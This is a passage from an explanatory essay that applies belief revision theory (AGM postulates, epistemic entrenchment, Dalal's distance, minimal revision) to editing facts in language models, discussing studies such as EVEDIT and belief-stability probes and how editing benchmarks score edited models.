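The four-sentence base has two largest subsets that are consistent with the edit, which logicians call maximal consistent subsets. Both contain "Paris is in France". One adds "Rome is in Italy", which puts the Tower in Italy, and the other adds "The Tower is in France", which puts Rome in France. A selection function picks one or more such subsets, and the agent keeps what they have in common. The central theorem, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a method of contracting a belief set satisfies the six basic postulates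 if and only if some selection function generates it. Any selection function will do, so the postulates permit a class of revisions rather than a single one.

The class is large. If only two questions are open, whether Rome is in Italy or France and whether Paris is in France, there are four possible worlds with the Tower in Rome. Since the old beliefs contradict the edit, the agent may end up treating any non-empty subset of these worlds as possible, which makes $2^4 - 1 = 15$ permitted results. The two supplementary postulates don't reduce this number for a single edit, because they only constrain how an agent's responses to different edits fit together. With ten such questions there are 1,024 worlds, and the number of permitted results has 309 digits.

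Adopting a single largest subset goes wrong on closed belief sets, even though it seems the best way to keep as much as possible. Doyle (1991), in *Rational Belief Revision*, reports Gärdenfors's finding that an agent who revises a contradicted belief set this way ends up with an opinion on every question. For example, an agent who believes that the Tower is not in Rome also believes, by classical logic, "if the Tower is in Rome, it is raining in Oslo" and "if the Tower is in Rome, it is not raining in Oslo". Both can't survive the edit, but a largest subset always contains one of them, so the agent infers the weather in Oslo from the location of the Tower. To avoid this, it has to select several subsets and keep only the beliefs they share. A belief base rarely contains such conditionals, and Doyle cites a result by Bernhard Nebel that picking one subset of a base can be as rational as the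 more elaborate methods.

### Epistemic entrenchment

Gärdenfors proposed that an agent should rank its beliefs by how reluctantly it would give them up, and use this ranking, which he called epistemic entrenchment, to choose which ones to drop. Here $p \leq q$ means that $q$ is at least as entrenched as $p$, $p < q$ means that $q$ is more entrenched than $p$, and $p \vdash q$ means that $q$ follows from $p$. Gärdenfors and Makinson (1988) required the ranking to meet five conditions. *Epistemic Entrenchment with Incomparabilities and Relational Belief Revision* (Lindström and Rabinowicz, 1991) explains the reasoning behind most of them.

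| Condition | Formal statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If $p \leq q$ and $q \leq r$, then $p \leq r$ | An agent at least as determined to keep $q$ as $p$, and $r$ as $q$, is at least as determined to keep $r$ as $p$. |
| Dominance | If $p \vdash q$, then $p \leq q$ | The agent can't give up $q$ and keep $p$, so it should be at least as willing to give up $p$. |
| Conjunctiveness | $p \leq p \wedge q$ or $q \leq p \wedge q$ | Giving up "$p$ and $q$" only takes giving up one of them, so it is no harder to keep than the weaker one. |
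| Minimality | If $K$ is consistent, then $p \notin K$ if and only if $p \leq q$ for every $q$ | Sentences that the agent doesn't believe share the bottom rank. |
| Maximality | If $q \leq p$ for every $q$, then $p$ is a logical truth | The agent is determined to keep only logical truths under any circumstances. |

A ranking fixes how the agent contracts. When it gives up $p$, it keeps another belief $q$ under this condition:

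$$q \in K \div p \quad \text{if and only if} \quad q \in K \text{ and either } p < (p \vee q) \text{ or } p \text{ is a logical truth}$$

The statement "$p$ or $q$" is equivalent to "if $p$ is false, then $q$". In the Rome edit, $p$ is "The Tower is not in Rome", so the agent keeps an old belief $q$ when it holds "if the Tower is in Rome, then $q$" more firmly than it holds "the Tower is not in Rome".

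Two agents have the same four old beliefs. Agent A is sure which countries cities are in. Agent B is sure that the Tower is in France but not very sure where Rome is. For simplicity, each agent's ranking has two levels.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Lower level | Tower in Paris; Tower not in Rome; Tower in France | Tower in Paris; Tower not in Rome; Rome in Italy |
| Higher level | Paris in France; Rome in Italy; "if the Tower is in Rome, it is in Italy" | Paris in France; Tower in France; "if the Tower is in Rome, it is in France" |
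| Gives up | Tower in Paris; Tower in France | Tower in Paris; Rome in Italy |
| Believes after the edit | The Tower is in Rome, which is in Italy | The Tower is in Rome, which is in France |

A third agent might hold "The Tower is in France" and "Rome is in Italy" equally loosely. It would give up both. If it were still confident that at least one was true, it would conclude only that the Tower is in Italy or France.

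Agent B's conclusion is silly, yet B satisfies all eight revision postulates because its ranking meets the five conditions. *Belief Revision I* (Huber, 2014) states the theorem that every ranking meeting these conditions produces a revision that satisfies the postulates, and that every such revision comes from such a ranking. A tester who wants to mark B down therefore needs a reason beyond the five conditions to reject its ranking.

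Lindström and Rabinowicz give a direct test for any ranking that compares every pair of sentences: after the edit, the agent believes that the Tower is in Italy if it previously held "if the Tower is in Rome, it is in Italy" more firmly than "if the Tower is in Rome, it is not in Italy". A tester would therefore have to ask the unedited model about these conditionals, because asking only where the Tower is and where Rome is would miss the difference between A and B.

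### Why probability can't serve as the ranking

A model's credences can't serve as the entrenchment ranking, although we have some ways to measure them, because they violate Conjunctiveness. An entrenchment ranking must place a conjunction at the same rank as the weaker of its two beliefs. But if a model has a credence of 0.9 in each of two independent beliefs, its credence in both together is only $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. A belief's entrenchment depends on the most plausible way for it to be false, while its probability depends on all the ways it could be false added together.

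The violation can leave the agent with contradictory beliefs. In the earlier example, the agent has a credence of 0.98 that the Tower is in Paris, 0.018 that it is in Rome and Rome is in Italy, and 0.002 that it is in Rome and Rome is in France. Assume again that Rome is in Italy throughout the 0.98. "The Tower is not in Rome" then has a credence of 0.98. "If the Tower is in Rome, it is in France" is false only in the 0.018 case, so its credence is 0.982. "If the Tower is in Rome, Rome is in Italy" is false only in the 0.002 case, so its credence is 0.998. Both conditionals are above 0.98, so under the contraction rule the agent keeps "The Tower is in France" and "Rome is in Italy". Adding the edit that the Tower is in Rome then produces a contradiction.

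Conditioning gives a Bayesian agent probabilities of 0.9 for Italy and 0.1 for France, so it doesn't need an entrenchment ranking. But the agent needs sensible credences about worlds it considers very unlikely, and those come from its background beliefs.

### Background beliefs

The same evidence can rationally lead two agents to different conclusions. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with the raven paradox, which Carl Hempel described in 1945. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so seeing a green apple, which is neither black nor a raven, seems to support the claim that all ravens are black. This is paradoxical because we don't expect to learn about ravens by looking at fruit.

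The usual answer is that a green apple supports the claim that all ravens are black, by an amount that depends on how many objects we think we haven't seen. Suppose that all the ravens we have seen are black, and we give a credence of 0.5 to the claim and 0.5 to the alternative that exactly one of the unseen objects is a non-black raven. If only one object is left and it turns out to be a green apple, our credence in the claim rises to 1. If 100 objects are left and a random one turns out to be a green apple, it rises only to about 0.5025. Someone who didn't know how many objects we thought were left couldn't tell which of these changes was right.

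What a model should conclude from an edit depends on its other beliefs. If a model wrongly believes that Lugano, an Italian-speaking city in Switzerland, is in Italy, and an editor edits it to place the Eiffel Tower in Lugano, the model should conclude that the Tower is in Italy. The answer key lists Switzerland, so a tester would record a failure of portability, although the model reasoned correctly from a mistake it already had. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier editing research that took a model's background beliefs into account when judging its answers. They recommend checking those beliefs first, by prompting the model or by reading its internal activations. For a one-step consequence like this, a tester can ask the unedited model where Lugano is. For an edit with many consequences, it isn't clear which background beliefs to check.

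### Requests that fit many worlds

Even complete knowledge of a model's beliefs may not determine which of them should change after an edit. If an edit makes the model believe that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, a standard test would measure how likely the model is to continue "Obama's nationality is" with "American". Hase and colleagues argue that nobody knows what this probability should be. One could look for the possible world most similar to ours, as David Lewis proposed for counterfactuals, but it isn't clear whether a Canadian Obama or an American Trudeau would be the smaller change.

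Whether the edit conflicts with the old beliefs depends on whether the model believes that people can have two nationalities. If it does, "Obama is American" and "Trudeau is Canadian" are both compatible with the edit, since either man could also hold the other's citizenship. Vacuity then requires the model to keep both beliefs. If the model believes that each man has only one nationality, it must give up one of those two beliefs.

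In that case, the right verdict depends on how the model ranks the two beliefs. If they are equally entrenched, an AGM agent gives up both and concludes that the two men are either both American or both Canadian. A model that answers "both American" has gone beyond its evidence. Lindström and Rabinowicz also allow that the agent may be unable to compare how entrenched the two beliefs are. Several revisions are then equally reasonable, and a model that answers either "both American" or "both Canadian" has adopted one of them. Doyle also rejects the assumption that there is always a single rational result. AGM needs a ranking of all propositions, and he thinks most subjects that AI systems have to represent are too incomplete and ambiguous to supply one.

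A tester can still grade the answers as a pair. If the model says that Obama is American, Trudeau is Canadian, and neither has a second nationality, it fails under every ranking. Benchmarks that compare each answer separately with one correct answer can't detect this failure, and they mark down one of the two acceptable pairs.

### Deduction anchors and editing boundaries

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, trace the uncertainty to something missing from the edit request. They call the old beliefs that an editor holds fixed the deduction anchor, and everything that follows from the anchor and the edit together the editing boundary. Write $A$ for the anchor, a subset of the old beliefs $K$, and $p$ for the edit. The model should remove the set $D$ of old beliefs that the boundary contradicts, and then add the edit:

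$$D = \{q \in K : \neg q \in Cn(A \cup \{p\})\}, \qquad K' = Cn((K \setminus D) \cup \{p\})$$

If the anchor for the Rome edit consists of "Paris is in France" and "Rome is in Italy", the boundary includes "The Tower is in Italy". The model then correctly removes "The Tower is in Paris" and "The Tower is in France".

Liu and colleagues argue that earlier research implicitly used one of two bad anchors. Researchers who tested only paraphrases of an edit assumed an empty anchor, while those who tested ripple effects assumed a maximal one, containing every old belief that doesn't contradict the edit on its own. Liu and colleagues prove that neither anchor meets their consistency condition, which requires that nothing that follows from the remaining beliefs contradicts the boundary. Their theorems cover any edit that contradicts an old belief and also rules out some pair of old beliefs without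 ruling out either one separately. The Rome edit rules out the pair "The Tower is in France" and "Rome is in Italy" in this way.

With an empty anchor, the edit removes only "The Tower is in Paris". "The Tower is in France" and "Rome is in Italy" remain, so adding the new fact creates a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Liu and colleagues call this failure knowledge explosion, and AGM's contraction step exists to prevent it.

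The maximal anchor also fails. It contains "The Tower is in France" and "Rome is in Italy", so it contradicts the edit, and the boundary contains every sentence, including the denial of every old belief. By Liu and colleagues' own definitions, the model therefore removes all of its old beliefs and keeps only the edit and its consequences, which is full meet revision. Liu and colleagues conclude that knowledge explodes here too, but their proof assumes that the anchor survives the removal step, and in this case it does not.

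They also prove that a suitable anchor always exists for such edits. The proof goes through the old beliefs one by one and collects each belief that is consistent with the edit and with those already collected. This builds a maximal consistent subset, which can depend on the order of the beliefs. An editor still needs a way to choose that order, which entrenchment was meant to provide.

The theorems assume that the old beliefs form a closed set, so the conditionals about the weather in Oslo are a problem again. If the anchor leaves any question open, both conditionals about that question remain, and together they imply that the Tower is not in Rome. Only an anchor that settles every question can meet the consistency condition, so a model that met it could never properly answer "I don't know". The idea makes better sense for a belief base, where an anchor of two sentences was enough for the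 Rome edit.

### Event descriptions as a remedy

To show that bare edits cause uncertainty, Liu and colleagues told models that one city is near another city in a different country, then asked which country the first city was in. The probability of the models' top answer was generally lower than when they were asked without the statement, and the drop seemed larger in models that reason better. The statements were in the prompt, so the experiment didn't test changes to weights. Lower certainty may also be the right response, because being told that two cities in different countries are close together is a good reason to be less sure where they are. The better models may have become less certain because they detected the conflict.

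Liu and colleagues' remedy is to replace the bare fact with a description of an event. They started from the 21,918 edits in CounterFact, used GPT-3.5 to filter out those that could not happen in the future, and had it write events for the remaining 15,157. For example, an edit about a musician's instrument becomes a story in which she was a professional violinist until 2023, took up the piano in 2024 and is preparing a solo concert for 2025. This preserves her past as a violinist, but it also presents the edit as a change in the world, so it can't express the correction of an error.

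Three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters generally answered with more certainty when the prompt described the event than when it stated only the bare fact, even on questions that GPT-3.5 had written from the bare fact alone. More certain answers aren't necessarily more accurate, though, and the event descriptions are longer, so they may simply contain more of the answers.

Liu and colleagues then tested editing methods on 500 events, with five questions for each. One of the five had no answer in the description, so the model was supposed to say "I don't know". They edited a version of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters and automatically scored how well its answers agreed with the event, from 0 to 1. The table shows the scores on the answerable questions.

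| Method | One event | Ten events |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.347 | 0.349 |
| ROME | 0.344 | 0.336 |
| MEMIT | 0.342 | 0.340 |
| GRACE, which stores edits in a separate codebook | 0.441 | 0.443 |
| Event description in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.662 |
| Self-Edit | 0.523 | 0.519 |

ROME and MEMIT had no measurable effect on agreement, and both made the model's text less natural. They take facts as triples, so the researchers had to break each event into several. In Self-Edit, the method Liu and colleagues propose, the unedited model writes questions about the event and answers them with the event's description in its context. The model then trains on these examples, reciting the event before each answer. With 59 events at once, Self-Edit scored 0.523 and the prompt scored 0.495.

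Self-Edit did badly at recognizing what the event leaves open. It answered "I don't know" to 32 percent of the questions where that was the right answer, and fewer than a third of its "I don't know" answers were right. Its training data may be part of the cause. In one example that Liu and colleagues print, the model generated the claim that the violinist had played professionally for ten years, which the description doesn't mention. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that an event with too little detail still leaves questions unsettled, and that they didn't try writing an anchor by hand.

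### Where a ranking could come from

Frequency in the training text is the easiest candidate to measure. But it doesn't give an entrenchment ranking by itself, because Dominance requires a sentence's consequences to rank at least as high as the sentence itself, and people don't write down most consequences of a common sentence. Nebel's method, which Doyle summarizes, avoids this problem by ranking only the sentences in the base, in any order. It prefers one subset to another if the first contains the highest-ranked sentence on which they differ. Nebel proved that the resulting contraction satisfies all eight AGM postulates for contraction, so we could rank base sentences by frequency and get formally rational revisions.

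These revisions wouldn't always be sensible. Suppose an edit places the Eiffel Tower in Lugano. The training text probably contains far more statements that the Tower is in France than that Lugano is in Switzerland. A model that ranked beliefs by frequency would keep the belief that the Tower is in France and conclude that Lugano is in France too. How often people mention something reflects how famous it is, and the Tower's fame is no reason to change the model's belief about where Lugano is.

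According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gärdenfors held that an agent should give up the beliefs with the least explanatory power and informational value, and should generally keep laws of nature over single facts. In Huber's example, Sophia believes that it will rain on Tuesday, that it will be sunny on Wednesday, and that forecasts are never wrong. She then learns that the forecast is for rain on both days. If her belief about forecasts is the most entrenched and her belief about Wednesday the least, she gives up the belief that Wednesday will be sunny. If her belief about Wednesday were more entrenched than her belief about forecasts, she would instead give up the belief that forecasts are never wrong.

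Explanatory role gives the right result for both Rome and Lugano. The Tower is in France because it is in Paris and Paris is in France, so if it is no longer in Paris, nothing explains its being in France. The locations of Rome and Lugano don't depend on the Tower. But explanatory power can't determine the whole ranking either. The belief that forecasts are always reliable implies that Tuesday's forecast is reliable, so by Dominance the belief about Tuesday must rank at least as high, although it explains much less. Explanatory power can at most decide between beliefs when neither implies the other, and there is no agreed way to measure it in a language model.

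The third candidate is a measurement of how well each belief holds up. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, start from a proposal by the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb that a belief should remain probable given anything else the agent doesn't reject. They define the stability of a belief $P$ as the share of those other sentences $x$ that leave it above a threshold:

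$$\gamma(P) = \frac{|\{x \in X : \Pr(P \mid x) > t\}|}{|X|}$$

Here $X$ contains the sentences other than $P$ that the model believes or has no view on. To find them, Dies and colleagues trained a probe on the model's internal activations to classify each sentence as true, false or neither. They set the threshold $t$ to the lowest probability of "true" that the probe gave to any sentence the model believed. To get $\Pr(P \mid x)$, they applied a similar probe to the model's activations for the sentence "Given $x$, $P$."

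They applied this to 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, testing beliefs about which countries cities are in, what medicines are used for and what words mean. The average stability of a model's beliefs had a median across models of 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words. A belief's probability accounted for less than half of the variation in stability, with a median $R^2$ of 0.46, 0.39 and 0.47 respectively. The same beliefs tended to be unusually stable or fragile for their probability in different models. This correlation was weak, with medians between 0.23 and 0.31, but positive for 99 percent of model pairs.

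Dies and colleagues then paired beliefs of similar probability and had a simulated user challenge each one three times. On average, the less stable belief moved more for 10 of the 12 models in each subject. The effects were small, and the 95 percent confidence interval included zero in 24 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. Estimating the conditional probabilities a different way pushed the stability scores toward 1 but ordered the beliefs similarly. This shift matters less for entrenchment, which needs only the order.

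The larger difficulty is that $X$ leaves out everything the model disbelieves, which for an unedited model includes "The Tower is in Rome". Stability therefore measures how a belief fares alongside information the model could already accept, whereas entrenchment is needed when new information contradicts old beliefs. A belief could be very stable and still be the right one to drop after an edit, as "The Tower is in France" probably is. The probe for conditionals may be more useful to an editor than the stability score, because the rule for contraction compares sentences such as "if the Tower is in Rome, it is in France", and the probe could in principle detect them in the unedited model. Dies and colleagues didn't edit any models or test this use of the probe.

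Doyle proved that when several partial and sometimes conflicting preferences guide revision, no method of combining them satisfies every condition one would want, much as Kenneth Arrow had proved for voting. An editor who combined the three criteria so that each made up for what the others miss would therefore have to drop one of those conditions, for instance by letting explanatory role override frequency and stability whenever they disagree.

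## Measuring how small a change is

Entrenchment relies on the agent to rank its beliefs. Another way to choose between revisions is to pick the one that departs least from the old beliefs, which requires a unit for measuring change.

Dalal (1988), in *Investigations Into a Theory of Knowledge Base Revision*, proposed a very simple unit. An atomic sentence, or atom, is one that we don't build out of others with words like "and" or "not", and a possible world settles whether each atom is true. The distance $d$ between two worlds is the number of atoms on which they differ. To revise by $p$, the agent keeps the $p$-worlds closest to any world it previously considered possible:

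$$[K * p] = \{w \in [p] : d(w, [K]) \text{ is as small as possible}\}$$

Suppose an agent believes $a$ and $b$ and learns that they are not both true. Making one of them false takes one change and making both false takes two, so the agent concludes that exactly one is true. Dalal compares this method with four rivals from the 1980s that keep only "not both". Dalal's method also satisfies the AGM postulates.

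Suppose we count changed atoms in a tiny world with two cities, Paris and Rome, and two countries, France and Italy. The atoms are "The Tower is in Rome", "The Tower is in France", "Rome is in France" and "Paris is in France", and a building must be in the same country as its city. Once the Tower is in Rome, the agent can either put the Tower in Italy or put Rome in France. Each option changes two atoms, so the agent can't decide whether both are in France or both are in Italy. If we add the atom "The Colosseum is in France", putting Rome in France changes three atoms, so the Tower goes to Italy, as it should. But if we also add an atom "X is in France" for each of two restaurants inside the Tower, putting the Tower in Italy changes four atoms, and the nearest world has Rome in France.

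### A change of atoms

Replacing the atoms can reverse the result even when the vocabulary stays the same size. Let $A$ be "The Tower is in France", $B$ "People around the Tower speak French" and $C$ "The Tower has an iron frame". All three are true before the edit, and the edit makes $A$ false. The atoms $A$, "$A$ if and only if $B$" and "$A$ if and only if $C$" can describe the same worlds, and they also all start out true. The table counts the atoms that change in each world where $A$ is false.

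| World after the edit | Atoms $A$, $B$, $C$ | Atoms $A$, "$A$ iff $B$", "$A$ iff $C$" |
|---|---|---|
| French around the Tower, iron frame | 1 | 3 |
| No French, iron frame | 2 | 2 |
| French around the Tower, no iron frame | 2 | 2 |
| No French, no iron frame | 3 | 1 |

With the plain atoms, the nearest world keeps both $B$ and $C$, so people around the Tower still speak French. With the paired atoms, both become false, so moving the Tower out of France also removes its iron frame. The sensible world, where people around the Tower don't speak French but it still has an iron frame, isn't the nearest in either vocabulary.

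The paired atoms can express everything the plain ones can, since $B$ is equivalent to "$A$ if and only if ($A$ if and only if $B$)", and they are sometimes the natural choice. *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages* (Parikh, 1999) describes a father whose children, Vikram and Uma, have gone to a movie together. He believes that neither is home. When he finds Uma at home, he should conclude that Vikram is home too. He reaches this conclusion if "Vikram is home if and only if Uma is" is one of his atoms, but not if he treats each child's whereabouts as a separate atom.

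Extensionality doesn't rule this out. It requires logically equivalent requests to have the same effect, but here the request is the same sentence, "The Tower is not in France", in both vocabularies. Each way of counting satisfies Extensionality, but they still give different results. Dalal adds a fairness principle, that the result should not depend on the names of the atoms. This principle covers swapping the labels $B$ and $C$ but not replacing $B$ with "$A$ if and only if $B$".

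The philosopher David Miller found the same problem in the 1970s, in work on closeness to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) explains that some falsehoods seem closer to the truth than others. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. A forecast of "cold, rainy and windy" contains one mistake, and "cold, dry and still" contains three. Miller introduced the words "Minnesotan" for weather that is hot if and only if it is rainy, and "Arizonan" for weather that is hot if and only if it is windy. In these terms, the true weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. "Cold, dry and still" then contains only one mistake, about the heat, while "cold, rainy and windy" contains three. The same argument applies to Dalal's measure, with the old beliefs in place of the truth.

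The results of probabilistic inference can also depend on the choice of atoms. Halpern and Koller's *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* discusses maximum entropy, a rule that spreads probability as evenly as the available information allows. If we know nothing about an object and the only atom is "colorful", the rule gives that atom a probability of 1/2. If the atoms are "red", "blue" and "green", and "colorful" means at least one of them, the probability is 7/8. Halpern and Koller prove that any rule that ignores the choice of atoms, when it starts from non-probabilistic information, can do essentially nothing but draw logical consequences. It can't even assume by default that two propositions are independent.

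### What editors keep small

Editors try to limit the size of the change to the weights, the change in the model's output probabilities, and the share of answers that change on a set of questions. Each of these measures depends on a choice similar to the choice of atoms.

The size of a weight change is usually measured by its norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose a toy network has an input weight $a$ for the Tower, an input weight $b$ for the Louvre, and an output weight $v$ that they share. Its scores for the Tower and the Louvre are $va$ and $vb$. Both are 1, and the editor wants to raise the Tower's score to 2. If $a = b = 0.1$ and $v = 10$, the smallest edit raises $a$ to about 0.2 and hardly affects the Louvre. If $a = b = 10$ and $v = 0.1$, the smallest edit raises $v$ to about 0.2, which also doubles the Louvre's score. The two networks gave identical answers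 before the edit, and the two edits have almost the same norm. The attention layers of a language model can also be rescaled in this way without changing the model's answers. A small norm therefore doesn't guarantee that the edited model stays close to its original beliefs.

Output probabilities avoid this problem, because two networks that compute the same function have the same outputs. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new distributions over outputs $y$, averaged over a set of prompts $x$:

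$$\sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\theta^*}(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose a model completes "The Louvre is in" with "Paris" at a probability of 0.9, "France" at 0.05 and "London" at 0.05. One edit swaps the probabilities of "Paris" and "France", and another swaps those of "Paris" and "London". The divergence is 2.46 for both, although the first edit leaves the model just as accurate. If we treat "Paris" and "France" as the same answer, the divergences become 0 and 1.99. As with "colorful", the result depends on how finely we divide the possibilities.

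The locality score, the share of answers that an edit leaves unchanged, depends on which questions are asked. For example, one edited model might move only the Eiffel Tower to Rome, while another also moves 20 other Paris landmarks there. Suppose we ask both models whether each of the 20 landmarks is in Paris and whether it is in the same city as the Tower. If their answers are consistent with their edits, the first model changes only its answers about being in the same city, and the second changes only its answers about being in Paris. Both models therefore score 50%, and using more questions of one kind would raise one model's score and lower the other's.

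| Unchanged answers | Moved only the Tower | Moved every landmark |
|---|---|---|
| 20 questions: "Is it in Paris?" | 100% | 0% |
| 20 questions: "Is it in the same city as the Tower?" | 0% | 100% |
| All 40 questions | 50% | 50% |

This is the case of $A$, $B$ and $C$ again, with questions in place of atoms. The same-city questions don't belong in a locality test because the edit ought to change their answers. But testers have to know which answers should change before they can interpret the score.

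The mix also matters among questions that everyone agrees are unrelated. Suppose one editing method changes 60 percent of answers about other Paris landmarks and 2 percent of answers about everything else, while another changes 10 percent of all answers. The second method scores 90 whatever the mix. The first scores 95.1 and looks better if 5 percent of the questions are about Paris landmarks, but it scores 86.4 if 20 percent are and 69 if half are. Drawing a new random sample of 100 questions with the same mix would typically move a score of 95 by only about two points. A larger sample would reduce that variation, but it would not help a tester decide what the mix should be.

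### Remedies and their assumptions

One response is to treat one vocabulary as privileged. "The Louvre is in Paris" seems a more basic fact than "The Louvre is in the same city as the Tower", and the triples in an edit request already reflect this preference. Raclavský, in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude*, opposes Miller's demand that judgments of closeness survive translation into another vocabulary. Halpern and Koller propose a compromise in which a rule must give the same answer under a chosen class of translations. For example, we might allow "colorful" to be translated as "red, blue or green" but not "red" as "sparrow". Their compromise assumes that someone can say which translations are reasonable.

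The right vocabulary isn't enough, since revising with the plain atoms kept the belief that people around the Tower speak French. Dalal allows some sentences to be protected, much like the core beliefs in screened revision. If we protect "$A$ if and only if $B$", revising with the plain atoms gives the sensible result that people there don't speak French and the frame is iron. The editor must then know in advance which connections to protect.

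Parikh's remedy divides the language by topic. A belief set splits into two parts if we can divide its atoms into two groups and derive all the beliefs from sentences that are each about only one group. Parikh proves that every belief set has a unique finest splitting. His axiom P requires that new information about one part leave beliefs about the others unchanged. If you believe only that Barbara is rich and Susan is beautiful, and you learn that Susan isn't beautiful, you should still believe that Barbara is rich.

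The axiom rules out full meet revision, which would discard the belief about Barbara, so it adds some of the locality that the AGM postulates lack. Splitting beliefs by topic also reduces computation. If 100 yes-or-no facts split into ten topics of ten, an edit within one topic involves 1,024 combinations instead of about $10^{30}$. Kourousias and Makinson, in *Parallel interpolation, splitting, and relevance*, extend the splitting theorem to infinite languages and show how to modify AGM's operations to respect it. van Benthem (2025), in *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy*, suggests using such results to make standard accounts of belief revision more sensitive to topic.

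Splitting still assumes a choice of atoms. Parikh notes that his results hold for any choice, so the plain and paired atoms each have their own splitting, and axiom P gives opposite answers for the two, as Dalal's measure does. Splitting can also miss real connections, because a belief set records that two things are true but not that one is true because of the other. An agent who believes both $A$ and $B$ automatically believes "$A$ if and only if $B$", so adding that sentence changes nothing. The belief set still splits into $A$ and $B$, and the axiom requires the agent to go on believing that people around the Tower speak French.

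Causal structure supplies the missing information. We can draw an arrow from the Tower's country to the language people speak around it, but none from its country to its frame. When the edit changes the country, we work out the language again and leave the frame alone. The paired atoms don't affect this result, because "$A$ if and only if $C$" depends on both the country and the frame and so changes when the country does. It would be false to draw arrows that make the frame depend on the pairing, whereas choosing odd atoms is only an odd way of describing the world. This remedy assumes that the editor knows the arrows. It suits a request that reports a change better than one that corrects an error, because a correction also casts doubt on the old evidence. Halpern and Koller also point out that belief networks, which represent dependencies between variables, require someone to choose the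 variables.

### Whether change should be minimal

Rott, in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, argues that the principle of minimal change was never the real basis of AGM's theory. The most direct way to measure change, which needs no atoms, is to list the sentences on which the old and new belief sets differ, and prefer one revision to another if its list is part of the other's. Rott proves that this method never favors one revision over another when the new sentence contradicts the old beliefs.

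Suppose two agents accept that the Tower is in Rome. The sensible agent keeps its beliefs about geography, while the forgetful agent keeps only the edit and its consequences. The forgetful agent loses an old belief that the sensible agent keeps, "The Tower is not in Rome, or Paris is in France". But the sensible agent gains a belief that is in neither the old belief set nor the forgetful agent's, "The Tower is in Rome, and Paris is in France". Neither agent's set of changes contains the other's. By this standard every consistent revision is minimal, including the forgetful one.

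Rott also argues against the maxim that an agent should give up its least entrenched beliefs. Suppose an agent is fairly sure that the Tower is open today and surer that it is not in Rome. The second belief implies "If the Tower is open today, it is not in Rome", so the agent must be at least as sure of this conditional as of that belief. If it then learns that the Tower is in Rome, it has to give up either the conditional or the belief that the Tower is open. Under the maxim, it should give up the belief that the Tower is open. AGM's own method keeps that belief and drops the conditional, provided the agent firmly believes that the Tower would be open even if it were in Rome. This is the better result, so entrenchment can guide a revision even if the maxim isn't true of every pair of conflicting beliefs.

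Defining minimal change as preserving only true beliefs doesn't work either. Suppose a model wrongly believes that the Tower is not in Paris, and an editor corrects it. Before the correction, the model also believed "The Tower is not in Paris, or the number of grains of sand on Omaha Beach is even". If the number is even, that belief was true, and the corrected model has lost it. Rott proves that correcting a mistake always loses some truths in this way, unless the agent comes to believe every truth there is. We would therefore have to decide which truths matter, and logic doesn't settle that. Rott takes no position on whether people should be conservative about their beliefs, and his argument doesn't refute the requirement that an edit leave unrelated answers alone. But that requirement has to be justified by what users want, because belief revision theory doesn't justify it.

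Minimal change is easier to define for the agent's ranking of possible worlds. A rule called minimal revision takes the most plausible worlds where the new sentence is true, moves them to the top of the ranking, and leaves the rest in order. Rott cites an example by Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl in which an agent with no opinions learns that Fred is a bird, then that he is red, then that he is not a bird. Under minimal revision the agent no longer believes that Fred is red, although the last thing it learned has no bearing on his color.

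Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?*, ask whether an agent that follows this rule can find the truth from a stream of observations. They compare it with two more radical rules, conditioning and lexicographic upgrade. Lexicographic upgrade moves every world that fits the observation ahead of every world that doesn't.

Suppose a guide at the Tower speaks only French, only Italian, or both, and an agent can hear the guide speak a language but never observe that the guide can't. To conclude "only French" after hearing nothing but French, the agent must start by finding one language more plausible than two. If the guide speaks both, an agent that uses minimal revision ranks "only French" as most plausible when it hears French, and "only Italian" when it hears Italian. It can switch between them forever without concluding that the guide speaks both,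 because each revision discards what it learned in the last. The other two rules reach the right answer once the agent has heard both languages.

Baccini and colleagues show that minimal revision still succeeds in many cases. If it starts with all possibilities equally plausible, it can learn any problem in which a finite set of observations singles out each possibility. This includes every problem with finitely many possibilities where the agent can observe both that something is so and that it isn't. Minimal revision can fail from other starting rankings, and an editor can't choose the starting ranking of a trained model. For it to succeed, each possibility must have some observation, true in that possibility, that rules out everything ranked as more plausible at the start.

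These guarantees assume that every observation is true. Suppose an agent with no opinions hears that the Tower's elevator is running, that the Tower is closed, that the Tower is open, and then, repeatedly, that the elevator is not running. The first two reports are false, and later reports correct both. Under minimal revision, the agent ends with no view on whether the Tower is open. Under lexicographic upgrade, it gets both facts right. Conditioning does worst, because the first false report permanently rules out the true world.

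The learning results concern agents that must discover the truth, whereas an editor usually supplies it. These results matter more when a model receives a stream of edits and some are wrong, because a model that changes as little as possible each time may not recover what it knew after the mistakes are corrected.

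## Testing an edited model against the revision postulates

Each of the four common editing measures can be paired with a similar AGM postulate. The pairs don't match exactly, and a tester who knows where they differ is less likely to read too much into a good score.

| Editing measure | Nearest postulate | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Success | The test uses one prompt, but a belief should show in many. |
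| Paraphrase generalization | Extensionality | The test rewords the question, while the postulate concerns rewording the request. |
| Portability, or ripple effects | Closure | The test assumes that certain old beliefs survived the edit. |
| Locality | Inclusion and Vacuity | Neither postulate restricts an edit that contradicts old beliefs. |

Efficacy is the editing metric closest to the Success postulate, but its single prompt tests only one way of asking. Slocum and colleagues' model used the false inverse cube law to solve physics problems but called the law false when asked to criticize it, so it would pass or fail Success depending on the test.

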